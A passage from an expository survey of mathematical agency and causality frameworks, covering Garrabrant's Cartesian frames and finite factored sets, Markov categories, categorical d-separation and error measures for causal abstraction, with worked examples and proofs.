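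Shah's summary is still the best explanation of what the framework is for. Shah wrote that its readers "should not be expecting some novel result" that shows how to find the agents in a neural network. A frame starts from the assumption that something has options. For example, Shah builds a frame for the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. In this frame, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least moderately warm. The mathematics allows this, so the theory can't be used to test whether a system is an agent.

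Shah still liked Cartesian frames, because people in AI safety had talked for years about where to draw the boundary around an agent, and frames let them compare the possible boundaries. Shah also judges such theories by whether one can explain their main results without the notation, and most of this one met that standard. The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which Shah found too unintuitive to include.

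There is little evidence that Cartesian frames have been used since then. The latest post that links back to *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* is one on goal-directedness from March 2022, and the link alone doesn't show that its argument depends on frames. By then Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which are also meant to derive time from structure but don't divide the world into agent and environment.

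## Finite factored sets: time and independence without graphs

Cartesian frames describe choice well but time badly, as Garrabrant came to think. In 2021 he proposed a successor, finite factored sets, which starts from a finite set of possible worlds. The theory defines what it means for one fact about the world to come before another, and for two facts to be independent. Under certain assumptions, one can work out the order from probabilities alone.

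MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of the talk that introduced the theory, begins with Garrabrant's reasons for wanting it. His main motivation is to reduce existential risk. He is trying to do this by working out how to align advanced AI, and for that he wants to be less confused about intelligence, optimisation and agency. His main strategy is to develop a theory of agents embedded in the environment they optimise, which he says leads him to "a bunch of weird math and philosophy". The theorems below are part of that work, several steps removed from reducing existential risk.

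The starting point is again Judea Pearl's work on causality, which infers causes from the pattern of independences among a list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) argues that the conclusions depend heavily on which variables are listed, and that this goes unnoticed. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason with the wrong variables. One remedy is to include every variable that can be defined on the set of worlds, but many of these are functions of one another, which Pearl's basic methods can't handle.

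### Partitions and factorisations

A partition of a set S splits S into non-empty parts that don't overlap. One can think of it as a question about an unknown element of S, with the parts as the possible answers. If S = {0, 1, 2, 3}, the partition {{0,1}, {2,3}} corresponds to the question "Is the number small or large?", and {{0,2}, {1,3}} corresponds to "Is it even or odd?" A partition X is finer than Y if the answer to X determines the answer to Y. The common refinement X ∨ Y combines the two questions into one. A partition with only one part is trivial, because there is only one possible answer.

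A factorisation B of a set S consists of nontrivial partitions, which Garrabrant calls factors. Whichever part we choose from each factor, exactly one element of S must lie in all the chosen parts. For example, {0, 1, 2, 3} can be factored by splitting it into small (0 and 1) and large (2 and 3), and into even and odd, because small and even gives 0, small and odd gives 1, large and even gives 2, and large and odd gives 3. A finite factored set is a pair F = (S, B), where S is a finite set and B is a factorisation of S.

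The size of S is the product of the sizes of its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorisation, whose single factor puts each element in its own part. A four-element set has that factorisation and three others, each made of two of the three ways to split the set into pairs. A six-element set has 61 factorisations, and an eight-element set has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences had no entry for these numbers, and added one in April 2021.

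### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of X. In the example, the history of "small or large" contains only that factor. The remaining way of splitting the set into pairs, {{0,3}, {1,2}}, separates the outer numbers from the inner ones. Telling which group a number is in requires knowing both whether it is small and whether it is even, so this partition's history contains both factors.

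A smallest set always exists, because if two sets of factors C and D each determine X, so do the factors they share. Suppose elements s and t agree on every shared factor, and let r be the element that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. By the definition of a factorisation, exactly one such r exists. It agrees with s on all of C, so r and s have the same value of X. It also agrees with t on all of D, because s and t agree on the shared factors, so r and t have the same value of X. Hence s and t do too. Garrabrant calls this way of combining elements the chimera function, and most of his proofs use it.

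Two partitions are orthogonal, written X ⊥ Y, if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if its history h(X) is a subset of h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains other factors. "Before" therefore means that every factor that goes into X also goes into Y, not that X comes earlier on a clock. Orthogonality alone is enough to define this relation, since X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

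The talk illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbours. Let S be the set of all possible runs from a starting board of a given size. The starting board determines the whole run, so S has a factorisation with one factor for each starting cell, which divides the runs by whether that cell is alive at time 0. The history of "is this cell alive at time 1?" is the block of nine starting cells centred on it, and at time 2 it is a block of 25. One cell at one time is before another if its block lies inside the other's, and the two are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. Garrabrant compares these blocks to the past light cones of physics.

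### Conditioning, and the fundamental theorem

Suppose somebody learns that the true world lies in some subset E of S. The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

- Within E, the values of the factors in H determine the value of X.
- If s and t are in E, then the element that takes the factors in H from s and all the others from t is also in E.

The splicing condition ensures that learning E hasn't linked the factors in H to those outside it. For example, let the factors be two coin tosses, and let E be the event that at least one coin came up heads. The first coin alone determines its own value, but it fails the splicing condition. Tails–heads and heads–tails are both in E, but combining the first coin from tails–heads with the second from heads–tails gives tails–tails, which isn't in E. The history of each coin given E therefore contains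 both coins.

X and Y are orthogonal given E if their conditional histories don't overlap, and orthogonal given a partition V if they are orthogonal given each part of V. The two coins are orthogonal, but not given that at least one is heads. They are also probabilistically dependent given that event, because if the first is tails, the second must be heads.

The fundamental theorem shows that this agreement is general. A probability distribution on F is one in which the factors are independent, so that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it. The theorem states that X ⊥ Y given V if and only if, for every distribution P on F and all parts x, y and v of the three partitions,

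P(x ∩ v) · P(y ∩ v) = P(x ∩ y ∩ v) · P(v).

In other words, X and Y are orthogonal given V exactly when they are independent given V whatever the probabilities of the factors.

The proof turns events into polynomials. Each part of each factor becomes an unknown, and each event becomes a sum with one term per element, which is the product of the unknowns for the parts containing that element. Substituting probabilities for the unknowns gives the probability of the event. For two coins, with unknowns h₁ and t₁ for the first and h₂ and t₂ for the second, the polynomial of the whole set is h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which equals (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂). The polynomial for "at least one head" is h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂, which can't be written as a product of one polynomial for each coin. An event ties factors together when its polynomial can't be split into such a product.

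If X and Y have disjoint histories given v, the polynomial of v factors as A · B, where X depends only on the unknowns in A and Y only on those in B. Restricting to x changes A to some A′, and restricting to y changes B to some B′. Then x ∩ v has polynomial A′B, y ∩ v has AB′, and x ∩ y ∩ v has A′B′. Both sides of the equation equal AA′BB′, so it holds for every distribution.

For the other direction, suppose the equation holds for every distribution. It then holds for all positive values of the unknowns, so the two sides are the same polynomial. Suppose also that some factor b is in both conditional histories, and let p be the unsplittable piece of v's polynomial that contains b's unknowns. Since p divides the right-hand side, it divides the left. Polynomials factorise uniquely, as whole numbers do, so for every x and y, p divides the polynomial of x ∩ v or that of y ∩ v. It must divide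 the first for every x or the second for every y, since otherwise there would be a pair x, y for which it divides neither. If p divides the first for every x, then learning the value of X never affects the unknowns in p, so b is not needed to determine X. This contradicts the assumption that b is in the conditional history of X. The case for Y is the same.

### Two bits

Here is the joint distribution of two bits, X and Y.

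| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

The bits aren't independent. If they were, both would be 0 with probability 10% × 82% = 8.2%, but the table has 1%. Let Z be X xor Y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Rearranging the same four numbers gives the joint distribution of X and Z.

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | total |
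| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Every entry is the product of its row and column totals, so X and Z are independent.

To work out time order, Garrabrant considers every model of the four observed worlds, meaning every finite factored set F with a function from its elements to those worlds. He doesn't assume that the observed worlds themselves come with a factorisation. F may have more elements than there are observed worlds, which allows for hidden structure. Each question about the observed worlds becomes a question about the elements of F, and so has a history there. He infers that X comes before Y if it does so in every model in which the observed independences hold as orthogonalities.

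The proof uses only the facts that X ⊥ Z and that Z isn't constant. H_X denotes the history of X in some model, and likewise for the other variables.

1. Since X ⊥ Z, the sets H_X and H_Z have no factor in common. Since Z isn't constant, H_Z isn't empty.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H_X is in H_Y or H_Z. None is in H_Z, so all of H_X is in H_Y.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so every factor in H_Z is in H_X or H_Y. All of H_X is in H_Y, so all of H_Z is in H_Y as well.
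4. So H_Y contains all of H_X and also at least one factor outside it, from H_Z. X is strictly before Y.

By the same argument, Z is strictly before Y. Y is derived from X and Z.

Garrabrant also reads the example as an inference about concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1, and is also blue or green. Borrowing from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, he calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Someone who grew up with "bleen" could define "blue" from it and the digit, so definitions alone don't show which concept is more basic. But if colour and digit are independent, and neither is independent of bleenness, we can infer that colour comes before bleenness.

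### What Pearl's graphs leave open

Pearl represents causes with a directed acyclic graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Most ideas in Garrabrant's theory have a counterpart in Pearl's.

| Pearl | Finite factored sets |
| --- | --- |
| A given list of variables | All partitions of a set |
| Directed acyclic graph | Factored set |
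| Directed path from X to Y | X is before Y |
| X and Y have no common ancestor | X and Y are orthogonal |
| d-separation, the rule for reading conditional independences off the graph | Conditional orthogonality |

Given only the two dependent bits X and Y, Pearl's method can't determine the direction of causation. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both. Garrabrant's method can infer more because it treats X xor Y as a variable just like X and Y.

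That can't be the whole difference, because anyone can add Z to Pearl's list by hand. The usual search procedure joins two variables by an edge unless they are independent given some set of the others, possibly the empty set. Here it joins X to Y and Z to Y, but not X to Z. Since X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, both edges must point towards Y. Assuming there are no hidden common causes, Pearl's method now also puts X before Y.

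The graph search breaks down when the list of variables grows. Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, T, which depends on Y but is independent of X and of Z once Y is known. In his model, a third factor with three values sets T to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it copy Y. He proves that X is before Y and Y is before T. With all four variables, the graph search finds no edge between T and X or between T and Z, because conditioning on Y makes each pair independent. It also finds no edge between T and Y, because X and Z together fix Y, and a fixed quantity is independent of everything. The search therefore leaves T unconnected, although T depends on Y. Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues use this failure as their main argument against causal graphs in *Factored space models* (2024).

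To infer direction from independence, both methods must assume that X and Z are independent because of the structure of the situation and not by numerical coincidence. The table of two bits is also compatible with Y coming first. Suppose Y is 0 with probability 82%, and X is then 0 with probability 1/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1. This gives the same four numbers, but X and Z are then independent only because the probabilities happen to balance. If the 82% becomes 83% and nothing else changes, X and Z are both 0 with probability 1.01%, while independence would require 0.90%. If X and Z come first, they stay independent whatever their probabilities.

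The proof of the fundamental theorem uses polynomials, and a polynomial that isn't identically zero is zero only on a set of inputs with measure zero. So if we pick the factors' probabilities at random, the chance of an accidental independence, one that the factored set doesn't require, is zero. Pearl relies on a similar assumption, usually called faithfulness, and Garrabrant extends it to variables that aren't on the list.

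The assumption fails for two separate tosses of fair coins, with results X and Y, where Z is again X xor Y. Any two of X, Y and Z are independent, so the proof above would put X strictly before Y and, with the roles exchanged, Y strictly before X. In fact no model fits, because a partition orthogonal to both Y and Z is also orthogonal to Y ∨ Z, which determines X, so X would have to be constant. The independence of X and Y is structural, because the tosses are separate, but X and Z are independent because the coins are fair. Garrabrant lists this as a major obstacle, since four equally likely cases turn up often.

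Another difficulty is that measured data never establish exact independence, only that any dependence is too small to detect. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) finds that structural principles can sometimes, but not always, justify inferring causes from exact independences. The paper also notes that causal discovery usually assumes that it makes sense to intervene on every variable. That is doubtful for a variable like X xor Y, because changing it requires flipping X or flipping Y, and these have different effects. Anyone who admits all partitions as variables has to give up this assumption for many of them.

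### How much of this is category theory?

Garrabrant presents factorisation as the dual of partition. A partition of a set S is a set of non-empty subsets of S such that the obvious function from their disjoint union to S is a one-to-one correspondence. A factorisation of S is a set of nontrivial partitions of S such that the obvious function from S to their product is a one-to-one correspondence. Subsets become partitions, "non-empty" becomes "nontrivial", disjoint union becomes product, and the function changes direction. This move is familiar to category theorists, since reversing every arrow in the universal property of a product gives that of a disjoint union.

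The duality isn't exact. The mathematician and AI safety researcher Andrew Critch pointed out during the talk that Garrabrant was treating partitions as dual to both subsets and factorisations. Garrabrant answered that a partition can be seen as the counterpart of a subset or as something built out of subsets, and that the two views behave differently under duality. The category theorist David Spivak asked how factorisations combine. Two factored sets give a factored set on their product, with all the factors of both, but nothing similar works for disjoint unions. For example, a four-element set and a nine-element set can each be split into two factors, but their disjoint union can't, because it has 13 elements and 13 is prime.

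The 2021 paper doesn't use the duality after the definitions. It defines no arrows between factored sets, so it never forms a category of them, and its proofs use partitions, the chimera function and the unique factorisation of polynomials. Even the simplest categorical restatement adds little. History is an order-preserving map from partitions to sets of factors, which makes it a functor between partial orders, and it turns common refinements into unions: h(X ∨ Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y). Steps 2 and 3 of the two-bit proof use this equation, which is a compositionality theorem in the strict sense. But it takes one line to prove without categories, because whatever determines X and Y separately determines them together. D-separation also has a categorical version, but the theory doesn't need it.

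By the tests for the four uses, category theory supplied some language here, but the theorem that makes finite factored sets powerful is a result in combinatorics and algebra. Category theory may well have helped Garrabrant find the definition, and he thought it remarkable that such a natural notion seemed unstudied.

### Back to embedded agency

In the talk, Garrabrant focused on inferring time because it is concrete, but said that many of the applications he is excited about use factored sets to model situations, without inferring anything from data. The last part of the 2021 paper sketches several of these applications, with a warning that some will probably be dead ends.

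Finite factored sets give a new definition of observation. Let A be a partition whose parts are an agent's options, and W a partition that records everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and A is orthogonal to W given that E doesn't happen. The agent can then safely act as if E were true, because its choice can't affect E and makes no difference if E is false. For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and there are three factors: what it does if it rains, what it does if it is sunny, and the weather. The first factor observes rain because it doesn't affect the weather or what happens when it is sunny.

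The definition also explains why some puzzles in decision theory are hard. In one, a predictor fills a transparent box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. The agent sees that the box is full, but doesn't observe this in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice isn't orthogonal to whether the box is full. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent a larger sum if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. An agent asked to pay doesn't observe tails in Garrabrant's sense either, because what it does on tails affects what it gets on heads.

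Counterfactuals can be handled similarly, by using the chimera function to start from the actual world and replace the values of only some factors. In the two-bit example, with X and Z as factors, "what if X had been different?" has a definite answer: Z stays the same and Y flips. "What if Y had been different?" has no definite answer, because either X or Z might have changed. Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if it equals the common refinement of the factors in its history. X passes this test, but Y fails because the common refinement of X and Z separates all four worlds, while Y only divides them into two groups. This is relevant to the five-and-ten problem, where the agent had no sound meaning for "what would happen if it did otherwise". The test identifies when that question has an answer, but doesn't provide one when the test fails.

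AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview on an AI safety podcast, opens with a loop in chess. A player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and the reply depends on the move, so the reply seems to come both before and after the decision. Garrabrant suggests separating the guess from the reply and treating the guess as a coarser version of the state of the world after the decision. A coarser partition never has a larger history than a finer one, so the guess can come before the decision and the full result after it. This is hard to express in a graph whose nodes are all at one level of detail, and that is the best reason to think a theory of partitions suits embedded agents.

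### Limits and successors

The 2021 paper covers only finite sets, and extending it to infinite ones is difficult. Whether an infinite sequence of coin tosses contains finitely many heads doesn't depend on any single toss. Any set of tosses that determines the answer still does after one is removed, so there is no smallest such set and history is undefined. The fundamental theorem also fails. "Are they all heads?" and "are they all tails?" both depend on every toss, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal. But whenever the tosses are independent, at least one of these outcomes has probability zero, which makes the two questions independent as well. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem holds for finitely many factors, even if those factors have infinitely many parts. He hoped that a full extension would handle continuous time and so apply to physics.

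The paper also left open whether a computer can always decide if the data imply that X is before Y. To show that they don't, it can search for a model that fits the data and in which X isn't before Y. But models can be arbitrarily large, so without a limit on the size that matters, the search might never end. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* proves that the question is decidable. A decision procedure needn't be fast, so this doesn't by itself answer Garrabrant's further question about efficient inference. The reformulation also generalises Garrabrant's two examples from bits to groups, and translates Pearl's graphs into the new setting, where d-separation is equivalent to conditional orthogonality.

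*Factored space models*, by Garrabrant with Matthias Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell, presents the theory to researchers in causality. Their motivating example is an image, where the given variables are pixels and the causally relevant variables, such as the positions of objects, are functions of the pixels. They rename conditional orthogonality "structural independence" and prove a version of the fundamental theorem for it that includes the classical result for d-separation as a special case. They also discuss earlier work on the two-bit problem by Lee and Spekkens, so Garrabrant wasn't the first to look for causal direction in two binary variables. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) extends the notion to the infinite case, which requires measure theory.

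Nobody seems to have published a direct successor in 2025 or 2026. The introduction to Garrabrant's online series, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, promised further writing on embedded agency, but later work was mostly about causality and probability. The worked examples remain very small, with two or three bits or a toy grid, and nobody has yet used the theory to find the basic variables in a trained neural network. That would be a fair test of its promise for alignment, since the network forms its own concepts and doesn't come with a list of them.

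## Categorical probability and abstraction as a map between models

In a finite factored set, two facts are independent because of how the set is built from factors. Categorical probability, a field developed mostly outside alignment, instead derives independence from how a random process is built from smaller ones. It also offers a definition of when a simple model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Researchers who try to explain what a neural network is doing need such a definition, and several groups have recently proposed categorical versions.

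### Random processes as boxes

A Markov kernel is a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. If there are finitely many inputs and outputs, one can write it as a matrix with a column for each input. This one gives tomorrow's weather from today's:

| | rain today | sun today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rain tomorrow | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| sun tomorrow | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each column sums to 1. To look two days ahead, we apply the kernel twice. If it rains today, the chance of rain the day after tomorrow is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.44, because tomorrow may be rainy or sunny. Applying kernels in sequence is matrix multiplication, which is associative, so finite sets and the kernels between them form a category. A probability distribution is also an arrow in this category, because it is a kernel whose input set has one element and whose matrix has one column.

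In string diagrams, each kernel is a box and each wire carries a random value. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) builds on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. It adds two operations to every wire, one that copies a value and one that discards it. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category with these operations, subject to a few rules. Copying a value and then discarding one copy leaves the original value. The two copies are interchangeable, and a third copy can be made from either. Copying a pair means copying each member. Running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. For matrices, this last rule means that each column sums to 1.

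Copying has no rule like the last one, because copying the result of one coin toss is not the same as tossing twice. If it rains today, two separate runs of the weather kernel agree only with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fritz calls a process deterministic if copying its result is the same as copying its input and running it on each copy. A finite matrix is deterministic exactly when its entries are all 0 or 1.

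Many systems besides finite matrices satisfy the rules. They include linear maps with added Gaussian noise and kernels between general measurable spaces, which is the setting of ordinary continuous probability. Another system has no probabilities, and a process in it assigns each input a non-empty set of possible outputs. A theorem that follows from the rules alone holds in all these systems. Fritz compares measure theory, the usual foundation of probability, to machine code, and these rules to a high-level programming language.

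### Independence as the shape of a diagram

We can draw a joint distribution of X, Y and Z as a box with no inputs and three output wires. X and Y are independent given Z if

P(x, y, z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) · P(z).

In a Markov category, the corresponding condition is that the box can be redrawn so that a smaller box produces Z and the Z wire then splits into three. One copy leaves the diagram, and the other two go into separate boxes that produce X and Y, so those two boxes are connected only through Z. The condition doesn't involve numbers, so it also applies when we only track which values are possible. There it means that once we know z, the possible values of X don't depend on the value of Y.

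In a causal graph, Pearl's d-separation finds such independences. Suppose the season (Z) affects whether the sprinkler runs (X) and whether it rains (Y), and X and Y both affect whether the grass is wet (W). Applying the classical rule means checking every path between X and Y, because conditioning on a common cause blocks a path and conditioning on a common effect opens one. *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022) replaces this with a test on a string diagram. Z separates X from Y if discarding every other variable and cutting the Z wire leaves X and Y disconnected.

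In the garden, discarding W also removes the box that produces it, because running a process and discarding the output is the same as not running it. Cutting Z then leaves the sprinkler in one piece and the rain in another, so they are independent given the season. If we also condition on W, we can't discard it, so its box stays in the diagram and joins the sprinkler to the rain even after we cut Z and W. They should be dependent in this case, because if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

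Fritz and Klingler prove that if the diagram separates into disconnected pieces under this test, the independence holds in every process of that form. They also prove the converse, that a process with all the independences implied by a diagram can be decomposed as the diagram shows. The converse requires that any process with outputs X and Y can be run in stages, generating Y first and then X from Y and the input. This is possible for finite sets, Gaussian kernels and standard continuous variables, but not for arbitrary measurable spaces.

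### Known theorems in wider generality

The theorem was already known for ordinary causal graphs. Fritz and Klingler credit earlier authors with proving it for continuous variables, first for those with densities and then more generally. Their version also covers processes with inputs, boxes with several outputs, and diagrams that use the same box repeatedly. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, reuses a box because the same rule gives the next state at every step. Fritz and Klingler acknowledge that workarounds can fit such cases into ordinary graphs. Their proof also gives a d-separation theorem for networks of possibilities, which meets the test for transfer, although only modestly.

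Fritz's results on statistics are similar. If we toss a coin of unknown bias ten times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because once we know it, the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. The Fisher–Neyman theorem characterises sufficient statistics by how the probabilities factorise. Fritz proves a theorem that he describes as a close relative of this one, and it gives the usual theorem for finite sets.

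Fritz also proves an abstract form of Basu's theorem, which is that any complete sufficient statistic is independent of any ancillary statistic. A statistic is ancillary if its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown parameter, and complete if, roughly, no non-trivial function of it averages to zero for every value of the parameter. For example, if measurements come from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean, their average is complete and sufficient and their spread is ancillary, so the two are independent. A third theorem, Bahadur's, is that if a minimal sufficient statistic exists, every complete sufficient statistic is minimal. All three theorems are decades old, but Fritz's versions hold in any Markov category with the required properties, including categories of stochastic processes, in which whole histories take the place of single values.

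One result in the paper settled an open problem about reversing kernels. By Bayes' rule, a kernel from X to Y and a prior on X give a kernel from Y back to X. Clerc, Danos, Dahlqvist and Garnier had asked whether this reversal behaves well as an operation on a category of kernels. Fritz shows that it does, respecting both composition and the placing of kernels side by side. Because the question was already about categories, the answer is only weak evidence that other fields need them.

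The diagrammatic proofs are short and visual, partly because they take the axioms as given. Fritz acknowledges that some of the difficulty lies in showing that ordinary probability satisfies those axioms. He hoped the framework would also lead to new and more complex theorems in statistics.

### When a coarse model is exact

Suppose a machine has three internal states, a, b and c, and sounds an alarm with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. An engineer wants a simpler model with two states, "hot" for a or b and "cool" for c. There are two ways to predict the alarm from the machine's detailed state. One is to run the detailed model. The other is to translate the state into "hot" or "cool" and then run the coarse model. The coarse model is exact if both ways give the same distribution from every starting state, which is to say that a square commutes:

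(coarse model) ∘ (merging map) = (detailed model).

In general, a second map simplifies the outcomes by merging them too, but the outcome here is already simple. The coarse model here, which gives the outcome a 0.9 chance for "hot" and a 0.2 chance for "cool", is exact.

If b instead sounds the alarm with probability 0.7, no coarse model with these two states is exact, because "hot" would need to have a chance of both 0.9 and 0.7. We can still look for the coarse model with the smallest worst error, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, which here is the difference in the chance of an alarm. If the coarse model gives "hot" a chance of h, its worst error is the larger of |0.9 − h| and |0.7 − h|, which is smallest at h = 0.8, where it is 0.1. The smallest worst error would be 0.25 if we merged b with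 c, and 0.35 if we merged a with c.

An exact square can also be useless. If the coarse model leaves out whether the alarm sounded, the square commutes whatever the probabilities are, but the model no longer predicts anything. So commuting shows that a summary is consistent with the detailed model, but not that it has kept what we care about.

Causal models add interventions. In such a model, each variable has a kernel that takes its direct causes as input, and the intervention do(X = x) removes X's kernel and fixes X at x. A coarse causal model must match the detailed one's predictions under interventions as well as under passive observation.

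Agreement about interventions is hard to define, because a coarse intervention can correspond to many detailed ones. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) give the example of lowering total cholesterol, which many different diets can do, though they may affect "good" and "bad" cholesterol differently. They therefore require the modeller to supply an intervention kernel, which gives a distribution over detailed interventions for each coarse one. To find a coarse model's error, one samples a detailed intervention from this distribution, runs the detailed model, translates the result into coarse terms, and compares it with the coarse model's prediction.

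This standard is more lenient than the one in the alarm example. If "make it hot" means choosing a or b by a fair coin toss, the detailed model sounds the alarm with probability 0.8. A coarse model with h = 0.8 then predicts the result exactly, although it is off by 0.1 for each state separately. Rischel and Weichwald expect the error to be large when the possible implementations of an intervention have very different effects, but here the averaging hides the difference. An error of zero is therefore safe to rely on only while people keep choosing among the implementations in the same proportions.

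### Errors that add up

Scientists often simplify a model in several steps and check each new model only against the previous one. Rischel and Weichwald wanted an error measure that justifies this practice. If M′ approximates M with error e, and M″ approximates M′ with error e′, then M″ should approximate M with error at most e + e′.

They show that a standard choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, doesn't behave this way. Their model M has two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100 chosen uniformly at random, and a temperature n from 1 to 100. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n² if both are at 100, to 1/n³ if only the first is, and to 1/100ⁿ otherwise. M′ ignores the second air conditioner, and M″ ignores both.

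Suppose somebody sets both to 100. The divergence between the predictions of M and M′ is then 0.22, and between those of M′ and M″ it is 0.39. Between those of M and M″ it is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the other two, 0.61. M gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, while M″ gives about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give 1.2%). For any small ε and any large K, one can build models in which each step has a divergence of at most ε and the overall divergence is more than K.

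Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. This is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the information a sample gives about which of two distributions it came from, when a fair coin toss chooses the distribution. With this measure, the two steps in the example have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole has an error of 0.37, less than their sum.

The proof that errors add up uses two facts about the distance. It satisfies the triangle inequality, and passing two distributions through the same kernel never moves them further apart. M″ differs from the prediction obtained from M′ by at most e′. That prediction contains M′ between the kernels that translate interventions and measurements. Replacing M′ by M changes the inner part by at most e, and the surrounding kernels can't amplify the change. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most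 e + e′.

Total variation distance has both properties too, so errors also add up in the alarm example. The first merger left an error of 0.1, with "hot" at 0.8 and "cool" at 0.2. Merging these into a single state with a chance of 0.5 adds an error of 0.3. The final model is off by 0.4 for state a, the sum of the two errors. Simplifying in steps can also produce a larger error than simplifying all at once. Merging the three original states directly would give a chance of 0.55, which is off by at most 0.35.

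The proof didn't need the categorical framing. It takes a few lines of ordinary probability, and Rischel and Weichwald point out that it works for any distance with the two properties. In categorical language, these properties mean that the category of finite kernels is enriched in metric spaces, so any two arrows with the same start and end have a distance between them, and composition doesn't increase it. The idea of chaining abstractions didn't come from category theory either, since earlier authors had already proved that exact transformations of causal models can be chained.

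The framing did make the two requirements easy to see and check separately. KL divergence fails the triangle inequality. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, satisfies it but can fail the other requirement. If a map sends two points that are one unit apart to points two units apart, the distance between the distributions concentrated at those points doubles. Perrone's *Categorical Information Geometry* extends the idea by combining Markov categories with divergences to recover entropy and the data-processing inequalities, which say that processing data can't create information. These results were also already known.

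Chaining errors is useful because nobody has a true model of the world to compare against. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game in which one player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out in reality or sample from the model. The other player sees the outcome and states how likely it is to be real. The second player's best average score measures how far the model is from reality. Once experiments have established this distance for a detailed model, we can bound the error of a simplified model without further experiments by adding the error of the simplification.

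Even if an error measure adds up along a chain of abstractions, it may not add up along a chain of causes within one model. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a coarse model is exactly right about the effect of X on Y and of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z. This can happen if X and Y are independent fair coin tosses in both models, while Z copies X in the detailed model and is a separate coin toss in the coarse one. Setting X leaves Y a fair coin in both models, and setting Y leaves Z a fair coin in both, but setting X determines Z only in the detailed model. Rischel and Weichwald's error would be above zero here, because it compares the joint distribution of all variables under every possible intervention.

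Researchers who learn causal models from data have also drawn on Rischel's work. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses a definition of abstraction from his earlier work that allows any map covering all the coarse values and measures the error separately. An abstraction is consistent if this error is zero.

### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Recent categorical accounts describe the whole relation between two causal models at once. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) treats a causal model as a functor from the category of string diagrams built from the causal graph. The functor sends each wire to a set of values and each box to a kernel. A coarse model is an abstraction of a detailed one if the diagrams of the coarse graph embed in those of the detailed graph, and if there is a natural transformation, made up of deterministic maps, from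 the detailed functor to the coarse one.

The natural transformation has one merging map for each coarse variable, and for each causal mechanism, a square like the one in the alarm example has to commute. Checking these squares is enough, because the squares for processes built from the mechanisms then commute by composition. This is convenient because a model with many variables has far more possible interventions than mechanisms.

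Englberger and Dhami also work out which coarse graphs are possible. Starting from the detailed graph, one can merge two variables, or delete a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects. But one cannot delete a common cause of two variables, because the coarse graph would not explain why they vary together. The paper proves that if a coarse graph comes from these steps, Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions give valid answers about the detailed model, even if that model has unobserved common causes. This extends a theorem that Anand and colleagues proved in 2023 for merging variables, and the proofs are short and diagrammatic.

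They also reverse the direction of the natural transformation, which gives another kind of abstraction. The usual kind lets us merge values that have the same effects, while the reversed kind lets us merge values that the causes act on in the same way. In their example, 100 voters see two advertisements. If a group of voters responds to the advertisements in the same way, the coarse model can record just the number who voted in favour, even if a later outcome depends on who they were.

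Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, start from the questions that one wants to ask of a model, which they call queries, such as "what is the distribution of the outputs if somebody sets Z?" For every coarse query Q_H and matching detailed query Q_L, they require

τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X,

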